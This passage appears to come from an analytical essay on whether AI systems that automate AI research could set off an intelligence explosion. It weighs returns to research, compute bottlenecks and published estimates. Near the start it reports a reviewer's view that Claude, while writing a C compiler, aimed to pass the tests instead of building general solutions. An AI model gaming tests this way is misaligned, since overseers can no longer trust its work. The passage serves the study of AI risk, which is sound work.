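The compiler stops improving because it has gained speed but no new optimization techniques, and those techniques are what made it faster. In Chalmers's terms, G would have to be the ability to discover new techniques, which the compiler never has. Somebody has to rewrite the source code to improve the compiler further.

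Believers in the intelligence explosion had made the same point thirteen years earlier. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky compares a self-optimising compiler to somebody who buys a single bond and collects the same interest every year. By contrast, an investor who puts $100,000 into bonds at 5 per cent and reinvests 80 per cent of the interest has $100,000 × 1.04^*t* after *t* years, an amount that doubles about every eighteen years. A comment under the post adds that a recursive process can stay stuck "for a billion years" if its output is flat or bounded.

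So the two sides agree about the compiler and disagree about what else resembles it. The example shows that a program's abilities don't necessarily take off just because it works on itself, but it doesn't show that every program is like a compiler. It leaves open whether a program can do the programmer's part of the job, writing better source code.

A program can now do at least some of it. Anthropic's Claude has written a working compiler for the programming language C. A review quoted by Willison describes it as "a competent textbook implementation", the sort of thing a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project. The reviewer thought this remarkable, but also saw signs that Claude had aimed to pass the tests instead of building general solutions. Claude was good at combining known techniques but much weaker at the open-ended work that a professional compiler needs.

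That undercuts only part of Chiang's example. A machine can write the source code, but a textbook compiler uses techniques already in the textbook. For the loop to continue, machines have to find new techniques, and each discovery has to make the next one easier, or at least not too much harder.

Chiang and Chollet also argue that recursive self-improvement happens in civilisation as a whole, not in any single mind. *Until Its Time Comes*, a reply to Chiang, accepts this but rejects his conclusion. No individual could build a computer from nothing, and everyone who works on AI relies on tools, books and colleagues. Chollet inferred that AI systems would join this process, which would continue at about its usual pace.

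The premise is true, but it doesn't establish how fast progress would be. Research depends on how many researchers there are and how fast they work, and machines could change both. Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster but still had to wait for their experiments, and supposed, without deriving the figure, that progress might be fifty times faster. But Chollet's claim that brains were never a significant bottleneck would mean almost no speed-up, and he gave no good reason for it.

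### Sterling's two demands

Sterling joked in 2004 that people who leave their terms undefined end up dividing by zero, and some people had done that. Chalmers quotes a passage that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996, in which computing speed doubles every two years of work. Once machines do the work at their own speed, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months, and so on. Including the first two years, the times add up to four years, by which point there have been infinitely many doublings. Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete.

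Sterling's joke also applies to Bostrom's formula, as long as *I* has no unit, and to any forecast of a machine a thousand times more intelligent than a human. In the AI Podcast Clips interview *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, Chollet similarly complains that the whole notion relies on an implicit definition of intelligence.

It does not apply to versions that measure research output per unit of compute. With a fixed stock of chips and a fixed set of tests, a laboratory can measure how much compute it takes to train a system that reaches a certain score. If the laboratory halves that amount in twelve months and then, with help from the system it has just trained, halves it again in eight, the research is speeding up. If the second halving takes eighteen months, it is slowing down. Neither case requires a definition of intelligence, and both give an ordinary number,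 with no division by zero.

The objection applies again at the next step, from G to H. Cheaper training is G, and H is the far greater capability in science, persuasion or war that people fear or hope for. A believer who infers H from G without evidence is doing the handwaving that Sterling complained about.

His other demand, in 2013, was for machines that are "self-aware". Chalmers had already dealt with this by measuring intelligence entirely by behaviour. Some philosophers, including John Searle, hold that a machine could behave just like a person and still lack a mind. Chalmers disagrees, but he points out that the dispute doesn't matter here, because a system that produces apparently superintelligent work will transform the world whether or not it is conscious. Kelly, a critic of the singularity, also lists a general problem-solver with no self-awareness.

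A related but more credible objection is that a machine would have to understand itself before it could improve itself. Igor Aleksander, one of Chalmers's critics, argued that designing anything beyond human intelligence would require complete self-knowledge. But evolution produced human brains without understanding anything, and engineers train neural networks whose inner workings they can't fully explain. Even a compiler can make itself faster using a copy of its source code, without having any inner life.

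### Which objections have aged

Chollet's and Kelly's descriptions of AI in 2017 were reasonable at the time but haven't lasted. Chollet called the AI of the day hyper-specialised, good at playing Go or at sorting pictures into ten thousand categories. Kelly wrote that a general-purpose machine would never do as well as specialised ones. By 2026 a single model could write software, translate and prove theorems, and general models had replaced specialised programs for much of that work.

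Chollet recognised the change early, when OpenAI's model o3 scored 87.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024. Earlier GPT models had taken four years to get from zero to 5 per cent on the test, which measures how well a system adapts to unfamiliar puzzles. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet as saying that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated". He didn't say he now believed in an intelligence explosion, and the result doesn't imply one. That version of o3 also used a great deal of compute, so the score is better evidence of what machines can do than of how efficiently they can do it.

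Believers in the singularity also have a prediction to explain. According to a summary of Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a self-improving process should either flatline or "FOOM", his word for a sudden explosion, and anything resembling human-scale progress is unbelievably unlikely. AI systems have since taken on a growing part of AI research, and progress has so far neither flatlined nor exploded. Yudkowsky could reply that people still do part of the work, so the process is not yet fully self-improving.

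Better models don't resolve the other objections. A compiler run on itself will still stop improving after one round. Turing will still be one point at the start of a curve, a gain in programming may still fail to bring gains in anything else, and a series of shrinking improvements will still add up to very little. Chalmers thought the argument might depend largely on the proportionality thesis. A symposium on his paper in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* drew 26 articles, and he was mildly disappointed that none focused on the thesis.

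## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier

The proportionality thesis is hard to test because nobody has a unit of intelligence. Economists have data on a similar question about research in general: how much do a field's products improve when people double the effort they put into it? In AI, the products can do some of the research, so better software also means more effort. But researchers make the easy discoveries first, and the later ones take more work. The self-improvement reading holds only if the extra effort more than offsets the extra difficulty for a while.

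### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth, in which a quantity keeps doubling in the same length of time, can be slow. Thorstad calculates that if machine intelligence grew by 2 per cent a year, it would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. It would take twenty years if it doubled every two years.

In hyperbolic growth, as in Bostrom's worked example, each doubling takes less time than the one before. His thousandfold gain at 17.9 months amounts to about ten doublings. The first takes 7.5 months, and the other nine together take about ten months. All further growth has to happen in the last three days before the formula reaches infinity.

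The best-known hyperbola of this kind is the curve that Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted to the history of world population in 1960. It reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the population is a little over eight billion.

The curve had a reasonable basis. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and its growth rate had long been climbing. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) cites the economist Michael Kremer's finding that over the last million years population had grown at a rate roughly proportional to its size. More people had more ideas, and better technology could feed more people. Then people began to have fewer children, and by 2019 the United Nations expected the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

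Thorstad concludes that a forecaster can't just extend a curve that has been accelerating. That is right, and it counts heavily against a case that consists only of a graph. It counts less against a claim about a mechanism, because the population mechanism was real and stopped when better technology no longer led to more people. The corresponding link in AI is that better software lets a laboratory run more AI researchers on the same chips. That only requires copying a program, so the link won't break the way it did for population, when people chose to have smaller families, but it may break for other reasons.

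### When research pays for more research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this question with an imaginary laboratory. The laboratory has a fixed stock of chips, which at first can run one AI researcher who writes one paper a month. The first two papers make the software twice as efficient, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers.

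Suppose the next doubling takes six papers, which two researchers can write in three months. If the doubling after that takes eighteen papers, four researchers will need four and a half months. Progress slows down even though the laboratory keeps gaining researchers.

Now suppose the second doubling takes three papers instead of six. Two researchers finish them in a month and a half. If the number of papers keeps rising by half each time, every doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and the infinite series of doublings takes eight months in total.

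Research gets harder in both scenarios, but by different amounts. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of researchers, so progress speeds up if the next doubling needs fewer than twice as many papers as the last and slows down if it needs more.

Economists have an equation for this, which goes back to work by Charles Jones in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software, among other things:

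growth rate of software = *c* × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

*A* is the level of the software, *R* is the research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much it helps to have more researchers working at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast; if it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

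The ratio λ/β is *r*, the returns to research. It is the number of times the software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles once.

If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, *R* rises in proportion to *A*, because doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run. Substituting *A* for *R* gives a growth rate of *c* × *A*^(λ−β). As the software improves, this rate rises if λ is larger than β (*r* above 1), falls if *r* is below 1, and stays constant if *r* is exactly 1, in which case the software grows exponentially.

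To see what this means in months, take λ = 1 and suppose that the first doubling takes six months. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before:

| *r* | First four doublings, in months | Time to a thousandfold gain | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 | just under 20 months | about 20 months |
| 1.2 | 6, 5.3, 4.8, 4.2 | about 3 years | about 55 months |
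| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years | never |
| 0.8 | 6, 7.1, 8.5, 10.1 | about 12 years | never |

The difference between 1.2 and 0.8 is large in the long run but easy to miss at the beginning. The first two doublings take 11.3 months at 1.2 and 13.1 months at 0.8. An outside observer would struggle to tell the two processes apart during the first year, and real data are much noisier than this.

The threshold also doesn't separate fast progress from slow. Forethought gives an example in which *r* is 0.7, so each doubling takes longer than the last, but AI researchers have already cut the first doubling to one month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software improves 32-fold in about 300 days. After that, progress slows considerably.

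### What becomes of the infinity

When *r* is 2 in the table, the tenth doubling takes about eight days and the twentieth about six hours. Developers now train their largest models for months. Long before the formula reaches infinity, a laboratory would have to invent, build and test a better system in less time than it takes to start the training run.

Ord generalises this argument. An AI system has to exist before it can help to build the next one, so each round of improvement takes some time, which he calls the generation time. If that time never falls below some minimum, even a very short one, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period. Each round adds a finite improvement, so the total stays finite, however large the improvements are. The total can reach infinity in a finite period only if the generation time shrinks quickly towards zero.

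Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. For example, if a system improves by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next, 30 per cent the month after and so on, its growth rate rises for ever, but its capability is still finite after any number of months. This possibility is hard to see in many economic models because their equations leave out the time each round of improvement takes.

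Ord finds it quite plausible that progress will first run at a human pace, then accelerate as AI systems take over the research and the generation time falls. Once the generation time stops falling, growth would settle into a much faster exponential, and it would eventually flatten out as the software runs out of room to improve. The formula that goes to infinity would describe only the accelerating stage.

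Ord notes that even Kurzweil thought a literal infinity unlikely, remarking in 2003 that it is hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

On any fixed stock of chips there must be a best possible program, and *r* has to fall to zero as software approaches it. Forethought argues that this limit is unlikely to lie just above human ability, since humans are probably just the first animals on Earth clever enough to do science. That is a good reason to expect the limit to be some way above it. But the acceleration ends when *r* falls below 1, which could happen well before software gets near the limit.

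The self-improvement reading does not depend on progress becoming infinite. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster and the speed then stayed there, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

### Thorstad's five reasons

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He doubts that their growth could stay fast enough for long enough to carry them far beyond it, and he gives five reasons:

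- Growth this fast, kept up over many orders of magnitude, is an extraordinary claim, so it needs extraordinary evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find.
- A single bottleneck can hold up the whole process. If engineers make nine-tenths of a program's work instantaneous and can't speed up the rest, the program runs only ten times faster.
- Physical limits get in the way. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars.
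- Intelligence rises much more slowly than the computing power that goes into it.

The demand for extraordinary evidence is fair, but weaker claims need less evidence. Thorstad disputes the idea of a machine as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. A few years of much faster AI research would be less extraordinary. He has also softened his wording, from calling the growth assumptions "scientifically implausible" in a 2022 draft to calling them "undersupported" in the published paper.

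The bottlenecks and physical limits mostly concern chips, energy and experiments. His other two arguments are about research itself and are central to the dispute.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the fish near the surface that bite at anything are caught first, leaving the deeper, warier ones. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Rich countries spent over 60 per cent more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, while the growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

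His main example is the eighteenfold rise in the research effort behind Moore's law, a figure from the 2020 paper "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues.

Thorstad concedes that machines may cope better than people with one cause of the decline in research productivity, the amount that a researcher has to know. But he argues that the easier discoveries run out no matter who makes them, leaving only harder ones. Even a small loss of productivity in each round of self-improvement would become a large one over many rounds.

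He is right that AI researchers won't escape this, and the equation already allows for it through β. The question is whether the number of researchers rises faster than the difficulty, and the chip example is evidence against his view. Chip capacity doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, in line with Moore's law. The eighteenfold rise in effort over the same period is a little over four doublings. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an *r* of about 5, far above the threshold.

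Forethought cites similar figures from Davidson's earlier work, about 7 for computing hardware in general and about 5 for graphics chips, but warns that both may be too high. Chip research was done by people, whose number doesn't double whenever the number of transistors does, so progress didn't become explosive despite these high figures. The best-known evidence that ideas are getting harder to find therefore doesn't show that a feedback loop would slow down.

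The same economists also found an *r* of about 0.3 for the American economy as a whole, and Erdil and colleagues got about 0.25 when they reanalysed the data. If software research behaved like the whole economy, an explosion could not happen.

But Erdil and colleagues found that the data could hardly support any estimate. Productivity and the number of researchers had both risen so steadily since 1948 that 66 years of figures contained about as much information as three independent observations. A standard statistical test couldn't rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. They think this strengthens earlier criticism of how Bloom and colleagues measured research effort, and casts some doubt on the chip figures too.

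Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft, made a related argument against Kurzweil in 2011, which he called the "complexity brake". As scientists learn more about a natural system such as the brain, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to get any further, so progress slows. Kurzweil replied that the brain's design can't be as complicated as its wiring looks, because the genome that specifies it contains a limited amount of information.

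Allen's and Kurzweil's points about the brain don't matter much now, because engineers built large language models without understanding the brain first. Allen's brake could still apply to AI research, which would mean a high β. Kurzweil's reply about the genome doesn't address this, because the genome doesn't limit how complicated it may be to find the next improvement in AI.

### Straight lines and curved rulers

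Chips and memory have improved exponentially for decades, but intelligence may not have kept up. Thorstad cites a 2022 survey by Thompson and colleagues that covered chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In all five, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved linearly at best. If intelligence behaves the same way, its exponential growth would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially, and hyperbolic growth would require even faster growth in computing power.

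The trouble with this argument is that whether progress is linear depends on the scale used to measure it, as Chalmers conceded about measures of intelligence. Ord points out that the Elo ratings used in chess are logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, whether the players are beginners or grandmasters. A program that gains 400 points every few years can therefore be accurately described as improving either linearly, by its rating, or exponentially, by its odds of beating a fixed opponent.

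Neither Thorstad nor a believer in the singularity can show how fast progress is from the shape of a graph alone, because a straight line on one measure can be a steep curve on another. For the feedback loop, the useful measure is research output, so the test is whether software that is twice as good gets twice as much research done.

Thorstad also invited defenders of the singularity to name a measure of performance that rises exponentially, and wrote that nobody had. One candidate now comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls to 50%. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that this length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

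That meets the challenge as he stated it but doesn't resolve the worry behind it, because the computing power used for training was also growing about 4.5-fold a year. Tadepalli attributes slightly less than half of the improvement to better software. Ord adds that such a measure could go to infinity without anything dramatic happening, because the system would only have become perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test. It might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

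### The estimates

Several researchers have tried to measure *r* because it determines whether a fully automated loop speeds up. Before AI takes over the research, they can measure it by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human effort has grown.

Erdil and colleagues had their best data on Stockfish, a free chess program that its developers update frequently. They converted 255 measurements of its rating from 2013 to 2024 into efficiency, meaning how much less computing a new version needs to play as well as an old one. They measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran each day on the project's testing network. They fitted the equation to both series and got an *r* of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. That is a little below the threshold, but the standard error is too large to rule out a value above it.

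They also estimated λ at 0.39, which means that doubling the amount of testing made progress only about 31 per cent faster. This was the only case where they could show from the data that effort affected progress at all. But they warn that progress may also affect effort, since people may work more on a program when it looks promising.

A quicker method is to divide the growth rate of the software by the growth rate of the effort. For Stockfish, this gives 55 per cent a year divided by 23 per cent, or 2.4, almost three times the careful estimate. This method works only if both have been growing steadily for long enough, which they had not been in chess.

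Erdil and colleagues had only one figure for each of four other kinds of software, the average rate of improvement over a period of four to twenty-one years. They measured effort by counting the people who had published papers on the subject. Because they had so little data, they used a Bayesian method. They started with a wide range of possible values, from about 0.03 to 37 and centred on 1, and calculated how far one observation should narrow it.

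Tadepalli lists three later estimates, all from 2025. Davidson and Thomas Houlden made one, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made the other two.

| Source | Kind of software | Central *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Image recognition | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
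| Erdil and colleagues | Solvers for logic problems | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

The range for chess is a 95 per cent interval, which Tadepalli calculated from the standard error. The other four ranges from Erdil and colleagues are 90 per cent intervals.

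Some of these figures circulate in more than one version because Erdil and colleagues published quick estimates alongside careful ones. For linear programming, the quick estimate is 1.51, comfortably above 1, but the careful one is only 1.08. For image recognition, the two nearly agree, at 1.45 and 1.44. The lower end of the range for image recognition is 0.82, which one later paper mistakenly gives as 0.082.

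Seven of the eight central estimates are above 1, which favors the self-improvement reading more than you would expect from Thorstad's fishing pond analogy. But only two of the ranges exclude values below 1, and one of those is for a kind of software that has little to do with modern AI. The estimate for language models is the most relevant. The three estimates for image recognition overlap a good deal in subject and period, so they shouldn't count as three independent pieces of evidence.

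Eth and Davidson, writing for Forethought, started from the figures of Erdil and colleagues, which mostly measure how efficiently developers can train a system to a given standard. They thought *r* might be up to twice as high once they included improvements that multiply the gains from training, such as fine-tuning a finished model or running it faster, and that new abilities might double it again. Their best guess was 1 to 4.

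They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more computing power for experiments every year and a software intelligence explosion would not. These adjustments are reasonable, but they are judgements rather than measurements, and they are larger than the gap between most of the estimates and the threshold. The resulting range includes both progress that slows down and progress that keeps accelerating. Eth and Davidson nevertheless concluded that a software intelligence explosion was at least fairly likely if AI could do all the research and nobody intervened. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) more cautiously describes such an explosion as possible, based on preliminary evidence, but still argues that governments should prepare for it urgently.

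### A weaker hypothesis

The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson replied to Thorstad and other critics in the paper *Rebooting the Singularity*. They divide the singularity hypothesis into a strong version, which needs the demanding growth assumptions that Thorstad attacks, and a weak version, which assumes much less. They argue that the weak version has better arguments for it and is less vulnerable to the objections, but is nearly as worrying for AI safety.

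The division is useful because critics and defenders had often been arguing about different amounts of growth. In the example where software improves 32-fold in 300 days and then slows down, growth isn't infinite, but governments and safety researchers would still have less than a year to deal with drastically changed systems. An argument that growth must eventually slow doesn't rule out this case, which already includes a slowdown.

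Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also defend the strong version, using evidence from machine learning and a growth model related to the equation above. Their model adds another exponent, γ, for how research effort rises with software efficiency. They set it to 1 by default, so doubling the software's efficiency doubles the research effort.

### Whether copies of one researcher add up

One objection to that default is that a second copy of an AI system has the same education, ideas and blind spots as the first, whereas a second human researcher brings different ones. For example, asking a chatbot for research ideas in five separate windows won't produce ideas that are five times as good.

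Defenders of the model answer that the copies would divide the work instead of all doing the same task. If a machine duplicated the best engineer in a laboratory, the duplicates would start out identical, but they could retrain and learn to think about new problems. They add that duplication avoids a drawback of ordinary hiring, which is that once a company has hired the best people available, the next ones will on average be worse.

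This answer works well for ten copies but less well for a million. Science progresses partly through disagreement, and a company staffed entirely by copies of one person would share that person's mistakes, with nobody to notice them. Developers could train the copies differently or have them criticise one another, but nobody knows how much of the missing variety that would restore.

In the model, if research effort rises as *A*^γ, growth accelerates only when *r* is above 1/γ. That threshold is 1 when γ is 1. It rises to about 1.43 when γ is 0.7, which is almost exactly the estimate that Erdil and colleagues gave for image recognition. When γ is 0.5, the threshold is 2, above every central estimate in the table except the one for logic solvers. A moderate discount for sameness would therefore make most of the favourable estimates unfavourable.

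Tadepalli sharpens the complaint by pointing out that, in the standard model, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. The model therefore implies that some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

His own model, published in October 2026, divides AI research into tasks and distinguishes progress in capability, the share of the tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work on those tasks that a given amount of computing power can do. Improving efficiency alone gives the laboratory a vast supply of AI labour, but it soon has to wait for people to do the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, the laboratory spreads the same labour over more and more tasks. A software intelligence explosion requires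 returns above 1 for both.

To estimate efficiency gains, Tadepalli combined four published estimates of how quickly developers have reduced the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance. He gave half the weight to a study of the cost of running models, since that cost determines how many AI researchers a laboratory can afford to run. Combined, the estimates show efficiency improving roughly 2.5-fold a year. Staff numbers at the leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year, and comparing the two growth rates gives an *r* of 1.07, with a 95 per cent range from 0.45 to 2.52.

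For capability, he combined METR's measurements of how long a task AI can handle with data on how research work divides into short and long tasks. He estimated returns of 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. So on the historical trend, AI is learning to do new parts of the job more than fast enough, and the difficulty is making it cheap enough to use in quantity.

Tadepalli then ran the model 200,000 times, drawing each input from its plausible range. An explosion occurred in 49 per cent of the runs. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges reflect old and patchy data. The model may also understate what an AI system with better research judgement than any human could do, because it treats such a system as merely efficient.

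His most useful result is that much of the uncertainty comes from efficiency, which had the lower returns in 80 per cent of the runs. None of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

The estimate of *r* depends heavily on whose work counts as research effort. Tadepalli counts staff at the leading laboratories. Research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector have grown by only about 23 per cent a year, and using that figure would put *r* above 4. Erdil and colleagues had warned about this choice between a narrow and a broad measure of effort, which matters most when a field is young.

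One of Tadepalli's four efficiency studies is equally strong evidence in the other direction. Gundlach and colleagues retrained older types of language model with and without particular inventions to find the sources of a nearly 7,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. Most of the gain came from inventions that help more as training runs get larger, and only about a 2.6-fold gain was independent of size. The 2.6-fold figure alone would put *r* at about 0.1. The size-independent gain matters because training runs grew enormously over those eleven years, whereas the stock of chips stays the same in a software intelligence explosion.

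## What could hold the process back

Estimates of the returns to research mostly treat research effort as one quantity, which a laboratory can increase by running more AI researchers. But AI researchers also need experiments, which take chips and time. If thinking speeds up enormously and experiments don't, the laboratory will spend most of its time waiting for experiments to finish.

Thorstad's bottleneck example follows a rule that computer engineers call Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a job that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole job can run. If nine-tenths of a ten-hour job becomes instant, the job still takes one hour, so it runs ten times faster. If that nine-tenths becomes only ten times faster, the job takes 1.9 hours, so it runs about five times faster.

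People disagree about how much of AI research belongs to the slow part and whether that share can shrink, though nobody disputes the arithmetic. Unlike a computer program, which can't skip a step, a laboratory that is short of chips can run smaller experiments or choose them more carefully.

### How far thinking can replace experiments

Economists measure this kind of flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily a producer can make up for a shortage of one input by using more of another. A bus company with one bus gains very little from a second driver on the same shift, so its elasticity is close to zero. A farmer who can't find labourers may be able to buy a harvester, so the elasticity there is higher. If researchers become 1 per cent cheaper relative to chips, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use 0.5 per cent more researchers per chip at an elasticity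 of 0.5, and 2 per cent more at an elasticity of 2.

The usual formula, with equal weights on the two inputs, is:

pace of progress = (½ × *C*^ρ + ½ × *L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

*C* is the compute available for experiments, *L* is the amount of thinking, and ρ is 1 − 1/elasticity. Both inputs start at 1, so the pace also starts at 1. We can then hold compute at 1 and add researchers.

With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to 2*L*/(1 + *L*). Having a hundred times as many researchers speeds up progress by a factor of 1.98, and no number of researchers can more than double its speed. With an elasticity of 2, ρ is 0.5 and the formula becomes (½ + ½√*L*)². The same increase then speeds up progress by a factor of about thirty, and adding more researchers keeps raising the speed without limit.

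| Elasticity | 10 times the researchers | 100 times | 10,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 | no ceiling |

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and chips is below 1, a fixed stock of chips limits the pace of progress, however many researchers the laboratory runs and however clever they are. Ideas also get harder to find, so a laboratory near that limit would start to slow down.

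Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has used this reasoning to argue against a software intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes its argument, which borrows an elasticity of about 0.7 from a study of labour and capital in American manufacturing. Epoch thought an elasticity this low would end the explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold.

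Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought reply, doubts that the number from factories applies to an intelligence explosion. The economic studies typically cover changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas an intelligence explosion might change it by a factor of thousands. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms find ways of working that make better use of whatever they have plenty of. Davidson thinks AI researchers could make that adjustment in days or weeks.

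Setting both inputs to 1 today is also a problem. Suppose a laboratory had the same chips but only one employee, who thinks slowly. The same formula, with an elasticity of 0.5, would imply that a thousand brilliant colleagues could at most double the pace of progress. That is plainly wrong, because one person could never keep all those chips busy with useful experiments. The ceiling depends on how well a laboratory's staff already match its chips, and the formula assumes a particular match without evidence.

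Davidson guesses that the elasticity is between about 0.83 and 1, which would make chips matter little at first and perhaps a great deal later. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could deliver the equivalent of a hundred-thousandfold increase in training compute within a year. He relies partly on his judgement that a ceiling below ten times the present pace is implausible, and a sceptic need not share that judgement. His objections to the manufacturing figure are stronger than his case for a replacement.

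### Four companies, two answers

The obvious remedy is to measure the elasticity at AI companies. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) collected figures on staff, wages, chip prices and compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. The data cover 2014 to 2024 and contain 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu wanted to see how compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute.

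The first version of the model has two inputs, researchers and compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used so much more of it that wages took a smaller share of spending. This gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, so the two inputs look like good substitutes.

The second version measures compute by how many experiments it allows at close to the size of the company's largest training runs. Those runs grew so much that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they couldn't easily replace big experiments with people. The estimated elasticity of substitution between the two is −0.10. The true value can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would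 mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The choice between the versions matters a lot. If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion is possible provided the returns to research are high enough. If it is below 1, an explosion in Whitfill and Wu's model requires each improvement in algorithms to make the next proportional improvement easier to find, even with no extra researchers. If that were true, human researchers could have produced an explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

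The second version also weakens one of Davidson's best replies, that better algorithms let experiments run on less compute. They do, but the company also uses them to train a better frontier model, so the number of frontier-sized experiments it can run stays the same. Davidson answers that the world's capacity for such experiments has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence against the strictest form of the bottleneck, but weaker evidence about a fixed stock of chips, because researchers during that decade could also look for methods that work only at the new, larger scales.

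The data can't settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. They took that fraction from a single press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The exact fraction doesn't matter if it stayed constant, but if it changed much over the decade, either estimate could be wrong. The second estimate is especially fragile, because a constant fraction means a constant number of frontier experiments, which is one of the two inputs they wanted to study.

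The first estimate is also uncertain. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, which understates the difference, although the equal-weights formula would still put the ceiling at about 270 times the present pace.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, September 2026), a follow-up that Whitfill and Wu helped to write, calls the earlier findings inconclusive. It cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research and development compute for final training runs and 90 per cent for experiments. The definitions may differ, but on that estimate experiments used about nine times as much compute as final training, whereas Whitfill and Wu had assumed they used a third as much.

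Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could settle the question by randomly giving some of its teams more researchers and others more compute. Since that would be expensive, they also suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. No company has published results from such an experiment or survey.

### Smaller experiments and shorter training runs

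Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered the problem more practically in their earlier report for Forethought. If better algorithms make it possible to train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop can run experiments of that size. Small experiments can also sometimes predict the results of large ones. OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

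Eth and Davidson also expect a large supply of AI researchers to waste less compute. These researchers could catch bugs before an experiment starts, watch it constantly and stop it as soon as the answer is clear. They could also work on things that need little compute, such as better prompts and better software around a finished model. Eth and Davidson concede that progress might still be slower than it would be with more chips, so they lowered their estimate of the returns to research.

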